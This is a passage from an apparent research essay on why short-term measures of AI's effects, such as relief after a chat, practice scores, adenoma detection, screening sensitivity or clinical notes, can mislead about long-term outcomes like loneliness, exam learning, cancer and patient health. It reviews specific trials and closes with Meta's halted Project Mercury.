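The study also misses effects on people other than its participants. When a participant phones her mother for a recipe, the call may affect her mother too, but the study surveyed only the participant. Her friends still had their assistants, so they had no more reason to call her than before. If a whole town stopped using AI, the effect might be much larger, or the novelty of the break might wear off and the benefit might disappear with it.

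A two-week break also cannot show what years of use have done. Someone who has gradually lost touch with friends will not get them back in a fortnight, and if AI has helped someone find a job or manage an illness, those benefits won't vanish that quickly either. A short break measures the effect of pausing a habit, which could be smaller or larger than the effect of never having formed it.

Finally, participants knew how long they had to abstain and answered repeated survey questions about loneliness and social life. Many must have guessed what the researchers expected, and some may have seen people because they felt they were supposed to. The one-day break reduces this problem but can't remove it. Expectations don't explain everything, though, since participants who believed that quitting AI was good for them would presumably also have reported better moods, which they did not.

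### Whether early relief predicts later loneliness

On this evidence, relief after a session is not a valid surrogate for lower loneliness weeks or months later. The companion eased loneliness in 15 minutes, but the longer trials did not consistently find a benefit. The chatbot in the student trial did no better than a journal, three weeks with a companion had no clear effect on social health, and only the Replika study found a lasting benefit.

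These results do not establish a sign reversal, because the experiments tested different kinds of chatbot. Loneliness fell when people stopped using general assistants, which they had used mostly for work, whereas the short sessions involved chatbots designed to be friendly. Both results could be right, and a companion app might still help people who have nobody to call.

A chatbot could relieve loneliness after each chat and still make a user lonelier overall. Suppose a nightly chat lowers loneliness by 7 points for two hours, which adds up to 98 point-hours of relief over a week. Suppose also that, because of the chats, the user skips one weekly call to a friend that would have lowered loneliness by 5 points for three days. The user then loses 360 point-hours of relief. Tests before and after each chat would find the 7-point drop but not the larger loss. These numbers are invented, and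 nobody has measured how long either kind of relief lasts.

A trial that could settle the matter would have to measure both things in the same people. It would assign them at random to a companion chatbot, a general assistant or neither, record how they felt after sessions, and then follow their loneliness and their contact with others for at least a year. It would also need far more participants than most of the studies so far. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a simple comparison at the end of the trial needs about

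people per group = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.10 therefore requires about 1,570 people in each group. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would lower this number, but dropouts would raise it. If half the participants left within the year, the trial would have to recruit about 3,140 people per group. Researchers could randomise whole student halls or workplaces to capture effects on friends and colleagues, but this would require even more people.

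Even that trial would not establish trial-level surrogacy, which would require testing many chatbots, including some that are warmer, some that are more reserved, and some that encourage users to ring a friend. Testing twenty versions with 3,140 people each would take nearly 63,000 participants, plus a comparison group. A large AI company could fund a trial of that size, though a university would struggle to afford it.

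## AI tutors: better practice scores and later exam results

Delayed effects on learning are easier to measure than delayed effects on loneliness because schools already give exams. The quickest way to evaluate an AI tutor is to count how many practice problems students get right while using it. A later exam without AI measures what they can do alone. In the best-known trial to record both, practice scores rose but exam scores fell.

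### Practice and exam scores in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They randomly assigned about fifty maths classes, with nearly a thousand students, to three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

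The groups differed only in the help available during practice. Students in the control group had their textbooks and notes. Another group used GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, and a third group used GPT Tutor, which gave hints that teachers helped design. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The table shows average scores out of 100, based on the paper's first version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The scores for the two AI groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of each chatbot.

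| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent, a loss of 5.4 points with a confidence interval from about 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no clear difference to exam scores, where its effect could range from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2.

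Practice scores must have looked like a sensible surrogate, since students with better grades the year before did better on both the practice problems and the exam. The reversal with GPT Base therefore resembles the surrogate paradox. Asking the students would not have revealed the problem either. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and GPT Tutor users thought it had significantly improved their exam results.

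Practice scores ranked the two chatbots correctly, since students using GPT Tutor did better than those using GPT Base both in practice and on the later exam. A developer choosing only between the two versions would have released the right one. But the practice scores were misleading about whether either version was better than a textbook, and an A/B test between two versions of a chatbot has no textbook group for comparison.

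### Why the hints avoided most of the loss

GPT Base had instructions to tutor the student, but also to follow the student's requests carefully, and students most often asked for the answer. GPT Tutor had instructions to find out where the student was stuck before helping, and never to give the full solution. Teachers supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of likely mistakes. For example, if a student had not started a problem that asked for the equation of a line through a given point and parallel to another line, GPT Tutor was supposed to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

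GPT Tutor therefore differed from GPT Base in that it had the correct solutions and withheld them from students. To find out whether wrong answers had caused the loss in exam scores, Bastani and colleagues gave GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It was right only 51 percent of the time. If its mistakes had misled students, the students should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. But when GPT Base had used a wrong method, practice scores fell and scores on the matching exam problems did not clearly change.

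The AI's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its errors in method did, although students who were following the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. The researchers concluded that many students were simply copying answers, which they had a reason to do because practice marks counted towards their grades. With GPT Tutor, students sent more messages, spent 13 percent more time and increasingly tried to solve the problems themselves. The trial did not include a version that had the correct solutions and gave them to students, so the effect of the hints alone is unknown.

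The models are now three years old, and a current model would make few mistakes on problems like these. That could make practice scores even more misleading, because a student who copies from a better model hands in better work without necessarily learning more. For problems that GPT-4 always solved correctly, the study's estimates imply that GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 points. Scores on the matching exam problems fell by an estimated 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

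### Three trials reported in 2026

Three larger randomised trials have since tested newer tutors in ordinary teaching. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers schools in Sierra Leone, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers middle schools in Tennessee, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) covers courses at the University of Maryland.

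| Place | Size | Length | Endpoint | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | 8 weeks | Maths test by an outside firm | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | About 2,500 students in 18 schools | 2 school years | District maths test each term | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Maryland | 2,379 students of 30 instructors | 1 semester | Final course grade | −0.37 in sections of the same course |

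For comparison, the exam loss with GPT Base in Turkey was about 0.19 standard deviations.

In Sierra Leone, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons. They introduced the topic, had students work in pairs with Gemini, and led a class discussion. The estimated gain would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, although the confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Google and Fab AI equate the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That figure is large because students in poorer countries typically gain little in a year.

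Only 5 percent of the conversations focused on getting direct answers, and Gemini gave a solution in 2 percent of its messages. Students who were already good at maths gained the most. The result applies to the whole lesson format, since pair work and class discussion might have helped even without Gemini. Google has an interest in a good result, but the outside firm scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

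The Tennessee trial tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Students who were behind in maths used it in small daily sessions. Nearly all of them tried it, but the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days. Students used it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself, but use did not detectably change.

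Oreopoulos and Low found gains similar to those expected from Khan Academy without its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Control classes in 14 of the 18 schools also used practice software, so in those schools the trial compared one package with another. The trial provides little evidence about how Khanmigo would affect students who talked to it seriously.

The Maryland result is the most alarming and the hardest to explain. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university's provost had asked for a trial before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and used material chosen by each instructor. Besides the fall in grades, students' recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Effects on homework scores were null or negative, so this early measure did not falsely suggest that the tutor was helping.

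But Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 percent of students with access to the tutor ever opened it. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations. If the whole loss came from that 15 percent, their grades must have fallen by nearly 2 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical student into the bottom 3 percent. More likely, instructors with the tutor taught or graded differently, or happened to get weaker classes. With only 30 instructors, the estimate across all courses was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

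Even if the loss is real, it doesn't show that AI tutoring harms students, because most instructors left the chatbot in a mode that answered questions directly. At the end of term, only two had it set to tutor students.

### Whether an exam measures lasting learning

Each of these endpoints is a surrogate if the final outcome is what students can still do a year later. In Turkey, students took the exam minutes after practice, so it could not distinguish understanding from short-term memory. In Sierra Leone, the last lessons ended on 5 December 2025, and the AEA RCT Registry lists data collection as ending five days later. The Tennessee tests covered a term's work and were better suited to detecting lasting gains, but the results did not yet include the state's annual exam, which the researchers had also chosen as a main outcome.

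The Maryland grades came at the end of a semester, but they may reflect many things besides knowledge. A student who skips online quizzes can lose marks without having learned less, and an instructor who grades on a curve may give the same average grade no matter how much the class learns.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a smaller trial, in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. All of them then took a test without AI, and a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

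| Measure | Effect of access to AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Essay written with AI available | +0.34 |
| Test straight afterward, without AI | +0.28 |
| Test a week later, without AI | +0.21 |
| Essay a week later, without AI | +0.24 |

In this trial, the early measures correctly predicted the direction of the later effects. Students most often asked the AI to explain ideas, and those with access spent a little more of their time reading and less writing. Both groups spent the same total time on average, which removes a major risk of ordinary homework, where a student can have AI write the essay in five minutes and stop working.

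The students who had AI write for them handed in better essays on the first day, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. This fits the Turkish result, but it is weak evidence by itself because there were only about seven such students, 9 percent of those who used AI, and they had chosen to use it that way.

A short-term gain can also be too small to detect later. In a companion experiment that Oreopoulos and Low mention, AI help made students in one Tennessee class more accurate on the next question. On a short test a week later, the estimated effect was positive but small and imprecise.

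### Programmers learning a new library

At work, the usual early measure is speed. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which 52 mostly junior software developers had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

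The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but this could easily be due to chance. They averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who had coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors while working, and fixing them was probably good practice.

Anthropic, which ran the study and sells AI coding tools, also published results for six ways of using the assistant.

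| How people used the AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to check code and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

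A manager could not have used completion times to tell who was learning. People who asked the AI a few questions before handing over the work to it took as long as those who asked only about concepts, but scored 30 points lower on the quiz. The groups were tiny, though, and weaker programmers may have relied on the AI more. The quiz also came straight after the task, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not predict long-term skill.

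Some would question whether the quiz tested the right skills, because companies now have AI write much of their code. The same objection applies to maths exams, since few worry that calculators have weakened people's long division. Whether the objection holds depends on what people will have to do later. Programmers who supervise AI still need to recognise bad code, and doctors who work with AI face a similar problem if their own skills fade. A school student who never learns what a slope is will struggle with the next topic, even if the AI never makes a mistake.

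### When practice scores can be trusted

A practice score is a reasonable surrogate for exam results when students do the thinking that the exam will require. AI can do that thinking for them, and the score then measures the student and the AI together. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes this point about 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website where nothing stops people from using AI. Two programmers can submit equally good solutions there even if only one could have written theirs without AI. The difference seems to show in contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person.

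The Turkish trial is the best evidence that the way students use a tutor matters, because its two chatbots ran on the same model and the researchers assigned them at random. But forcing students to work alone first does not always help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested an AI tutor on 334 university students preparing for an exam. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who had to read by themselves first. These students may have wanted explanations, while many of the Turkish students wanted answers, so a restriction that protected one group could have hindered the other.

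How much students use an AI tutor is also a poor guide to how much they learn. Barshay describes an AI maths tutor called Goblins that an Arizona school district gave to 6,000 students. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But they may already have been more motivated.

A developer could get a more trustworthy early measure by switching the tutor off for a random fifth of practice problems and scoring only those. Students could no longer raise their scores by copying the tutor's answers, and the results would arrive as quickly as before. The developer would still need to compare exam results months later across several versions of the tutor and a group without one. Until then, a higher score on the unaided problems would show that students had learned something that day,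 but not whether they would remember it.

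## AI in colonoscopy and breast screening

AI systems for cancer screening raise the same problem as AI tutors. Doctors screen people to find cancers, or growths that may become cancers, early enough to treat them. Doctors can quickly count how many more they find with AI, but learning whether fewer people fall ill or die takes much longer.

### Why doctors count adenomas

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, because some of them would turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is the most widely accepted measure of how well a doctor performs colonoscopies.

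Strong evidence links higher adenoma detection rates to fewer later cancers. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* (2026) describes two large studies of interval cancers, which appear after one examination and before the next is due. In one study, patients whose doctors had detection rates below 20 percent were 10 to 12 times as likely to develop an interval cancer as other patients. In the other, each extra percentage point of detection was associated with a 3 percent lower risk. *Higher Adenoma Detection Rates at Screening Associated With Lower Long-Term Colorectal Cancer* (Cross, Robbins and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in a British trial of a shorter bowel examination, with a median follow-up of 17 years. In the Taiwanese programme described in *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program*, hospitals with high detection rates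 treated 29 percent of the patients but had 12 percent of the later interval cancers.

All of these studies compare doctors or hospitals with one another. A doctor who finds many adenomas may also examine the bowel more slowly and remove growths more completely, and those habits could prevent cancers too. An AI system that points out small growths might raise the detection rate without changing either habit.

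### What AI adds to a colonoscopy

During colonoscopy, AI systems analyse the live video and mark suspected growths on the screen. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises a 2024 pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy, and Digital Pathology* (2026) gives the same analysis's result for advanced growths, which are cancers and the adenomas most likely to become cancers.

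| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Adenomas missed, in trials that examined patients twice | 35.3% | 16.1% |
| Patients with an advanced growth found | 11.5% | 12.7% |

If each extra percentage point of detection lowered the risk of interval cancer by 3 percent, an 8-point rise would lower it by about 22 percent (1 − 0.97⁸). This assumes that the extra adenomas are as dangerous as the ones careful doctors find without AI. But detection of advanced growths rose by only 1.2 points, as the table shows, so the extra detections may mostly be small growths that would never have caused trouble, much as Baker and Kramer's hypothetical drug prevented only harmless adenomas.

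A Taiwanese trial supports this doubt. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,356 people at hospitals that already had high detection rates. AI clearly increased detection only among people with a positive stool test, and the increase came from the smallest adenomas. Under American guidelines, those findings also meant that patients should return sooner for another colonoscopy. Finding a harmless adenoma can therefore count as a success in the trial but lead to an extra examination for the patient.

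Two expert panels weighed this evidence in spring 2025. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) presents one panel's weak recommendation against routine use of AI. The panel found no direct evidence about cancer in the trials, so it relied on a simulation of 100,000 people in their sixties. In the simulation, AI had little or no effect on cancers or deaths over ten years, and the trials suggested that it would lead to more colonoscopies.

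The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against AI-assisted colonoscopy. Its *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025) estimated that, among 10,000 people, AI would prevent 11 cancers and 2 deaths and lead to 635 more follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. Many patients might accept the extra procedures for that benefit, but the panel had very low certainty in the estimates.

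Trial-level surrogacy is meant to test whether an effect on detection predicts an effect on cancer. Researchers can't test this for AI because they have dozens of estimates of its effect on detection and none of its effect on cancer.

### Detection without AI at four Polish centres

AI could also affect examinations that doctors do without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The AI was then switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it only on some days.

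The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterward, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less attentive without it. If they are right, many trials of AI are flawed because the same doctors work in both groups, and using AI can change how they perform in the comparison group. In the later period, the detection rate was 25.3 percent with AI and 22.4 percent without it, so a trial run in those months would have shown a gain of 2.9 points from AI. Yet both rates were lower than the 28.4 percent that the doctors had achieved before they had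 AI.

But this was an observational study, and several other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study included 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the study had no data on how long each examination took.

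The patients also differed. Those in the second period had a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas than women. Adjusting for age and sex left the estimated fall almost unchanged, but the reasons for many patients' referrals were unknown. Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. At the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 percent, the rate fell by 12 percentage points.

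The results with AI are another reason to suspect that something besides lost skill was involved. An earlier trial found that this AI system raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the doctors from 28.4 percent to about 34 percent, but with AI they reached only 25.3 percent. Either the doctors had become worse even with AI's help, or the patients had fewer adenomas, or the examinations were more rushed.

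Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. A commentary on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, interprets the results as a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from working with AI.

Even if the doctors did lose skill, the harm to patients is as uncertain as the benefit of AI. If the extra adenomas found with AI hardly matter, then missing similar ones without it should do little harm. The doctors may have been missing mostly small growths, since the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy was almost identical in the two periods (0.062 and 0.063), although the confidence interval allows for a rise or fall of about half.

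A better test would randomly assign centres to adopt AI or wait, then measure how well doctors at all of them perform without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work both with and without AI, in random order.

### Breast cancers that appear between screenings

Breast screening has better evidence because a Swedish trial followed women long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI.

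One group in the study had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

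In early results from the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, without more false alarms. But the researchers had chosen interval cancers as their main outcome, and they needed two more years to count them. These were cancers that screening had missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening was scheduled.

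The number of interval cancers, which are those that appear between screenings, matters because some breast tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. If AI finds 50 of these slow-growing tumours, the number of detected cancers rises by 50, and 50 women may have treatment they didn't need. The number of interval cancers stays the same, because none of those tumours would have appeared in that time. It falls only if screening catches cancers that would otherwise have come to light within about two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that interval cancers are typically more aggressive than others, so they are also the most useful to find early.

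Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total found at screening or in the interval afterward. The first row of the table is calculated from the published sensitivity and number of interval cancers.

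| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" these cancers goes too far. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20 percent worse than the standard method, and it narrowly did so. The result is still valuable because radiologists are scarce and AI reduced their reading work by nearly half.

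The two groups were almost the same size, but screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, the AI group therefore had about 65 more cancers diagnosed. Some of these may be dangerous cancers that standard reading would have found at a later screening, and finding those sooner could save lives. Others may be harmless, and chance may account for some of the difference.

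Sensitivity can't distinguish between these possibilities, because a harmless tumour found at screening counts as a success. If all 65 were harmless, leaving them out would reduce the sensitivity of AI-supported screening from 80.5 to about 77 percent, removing more than half of its advantage. Longer follow-up might show how many were dangerous, but the comparison will become harder as more Swedish regions adopt AI for all women.

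Interval cancers are themselves a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. They also don't measure the harm of treating tumours that would never have caused trouble.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Finding a disease or mistake helps a patient only if someone then gives better care. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested this with an assistant called AI Consult. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who treat patients on their own after three years of training and a year's internship. As clinicians type their notes, AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check for mistakes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red alert but can ignore its advice.

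The first study was *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) from Penda and OpenAI. Penda gave the AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

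Eight days after their visits, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily explain that difference, and outcome data were missing for about 60 percent of visits.

The doctors' ratings were also an uncertain measure of care. Two doctors reviewing the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict. They also saw only the notes, so if AI reminded a clinician to write down a question they had already asked, the notes would look better without any change in the patient's care. AI judges estimated a larger benefit than the doctors did. GPT-4.1 put the reduction in treatment errors at 22 percent, compared with the doctors' 13 percent.

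A second trial's main outcome was patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They measured treatment failure, which meant that within 14 days a patient came back with the same problem, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm, such as from a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients, and Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group it came from.

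The table gives odds ratios adjusted for clinic and clinician. A ratio above 1 means the result was more common with AI.

| Result | Odds ratio with AI | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
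| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Admission to hospital or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The notes clearly improved, but patients' health did not clearly improve. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment, the estimate favours AI by about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The direction changed partly because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics.

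One possible explanation is that AI improved the notes more than the care. Clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record, so the reviewers were partly grading the AI's writing. The trial found no clear change in specific decisions such as the use of antibiotics, although some of those comparisons involved few patients.

Clinicians also often didn't act on good advice. The reviewers considered 92 percent of a sample of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed only 20 percent of them. A newer model might give better advice, but patients would benefit only if clinicians followed it.

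The trial may also have been too small. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is a lot to expect in clinics where most patients recover anyway. Under the same assumptions, detecting a fall from 2 to 1.5 percent would take more than 30,000 patients. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to study rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

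Fourteen days is also a short follow-up. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect. A specialist confirmed it and started treatment. Njeri said that without the alert, "That child would have just gone home." If the child had then stayed well for two weeks, a trial like this one could have recorded the visit as a success. Short trials can therefore miss rare benefits as well as rare harms.

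### Randomising which hospital wards see a prediction

Hospitals also use models that predict which patients will get worse or need to be readmitted. Accuracy becomes a misleading measure of these models once staff act on the predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews research on such "performative predictions", which change the outcomes they forecast, and gives hospital readmission as an example.

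Suppose a model identifies 100 patients and correctly predicts that 40 of them will return to the hospital within a month under ordinary care. Nurses visit all 100 at home, and only 20 patients return. The model now looks inaccurate because the visits worked. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk, and the nurses may stop visiting them.

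After a hospital starts using a model, the model's measured accuracy can fall because the model is helping patients, but it can also rise because the model is harming them. For example, if a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withdraw treatment, the patient's death will make the model look accurate.

Comparing results before and after the model's introduction doesn't solve the problem, because staffing, patients and other treatments may change at the same time, as they did in Poland. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that many studies of hospital models rely on such comparisons and only a handful are randomised. It also cites reviews in which many AI early-warning systems failed to reduce deaths and some may have lengthened stays in intensive care. Randomised trials are also rare for language models.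 *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support systems* cites a count in which 19 of 1,048 studies of language models in real clinical use were randomised trials.

A hospital can instead run the model on every ward but at first show its predictions to only a randomly chosen half of them. In the readmission example, about 40 percent of the high-risk patients would be readmitted from the wards without predictions and 20 percent from the others. The 40 percent rate would show that the model is accurate under ordinary care, and the lower rate on the other wards would show that acting on its predictions helps. In Penda's first study, AI Consult similarly checked both groups' notes but hid its alerts from the comparison group.

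A stepped-wedge trial, in which wards start using the model in a random order until all of them have it, need not delay the introduction much, since few hospitals can train all their staff at once. Randomising whole wards is usually more reliable than randomising patients, because a doctor who sees predictions for some patients may start treating the others differently. However, it requires more patients, and a small hospital might have to join with others to get a clear answer. The trial loses its comparison group when the last ward starts. To find out whether doctors gradually lose skills, a hospital would have to keep some wards without the model for longer and test how well doctors on all the wards work without it.

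## Studies that were stopped early, and who gained from stopping

A study can detect delayed effects only if it runs until they appear. Companies can end their own studies whenever they like, and sometimes they gain more from doing so than their users do. In one well-known example, Meta ended a project after finding that people felt better when they stopped using Facebook for a week.

### Project Mercury

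In 2020, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a deactivation experiment code-named Project Mercury. It became widely known in November 2025 through a court filing by Motley Rice, the law firm suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat on behalf of American school districts. According to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who went a week without Facebook "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison".

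According to the filing, Meta then called off further work, did not publish the findings, and internally dismissed them as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher disagreed, writing that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

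Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a fuller reply quoted by Legal Reader, he describes it as a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects". People who believe Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better without it because they expect to. Stone says that the pilot failed to solve this problem and that Meta therefore went no further.

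The criticism is reasonable, because people who quit Facebook know they have quit. The 2026 trial where people gave up AI assistants had the same problem. A week is also too short to tell a lasting improvement from the temporary pleasure of a break. The documents behind the filing were not public when it appeared, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Outsiders could not judge the study's quality without knowing how many people took part or how large the effects were.

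But a flaw in a pilot is usually a reason to design a better study. Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they expected, then checked whether those who expected no benefit also felt better. The flaw also doesn't explain why Meta kept the results to itself, since it could have published them with a warning. However, the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which passages to quote, and Stone calls their selection "cherry-picked". The quotations show that employees disagreed about the findings, but they don't establish why Meta ended the project.

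### What later trials and court cases added

Published experiments support the direction of Meta's result but suggest that the effect is small. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) had already found that four weeks without Facebook improved well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. According to Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025), a much larger experiment before the 2020 American election recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and eight of its 27 authors worked for Meta.

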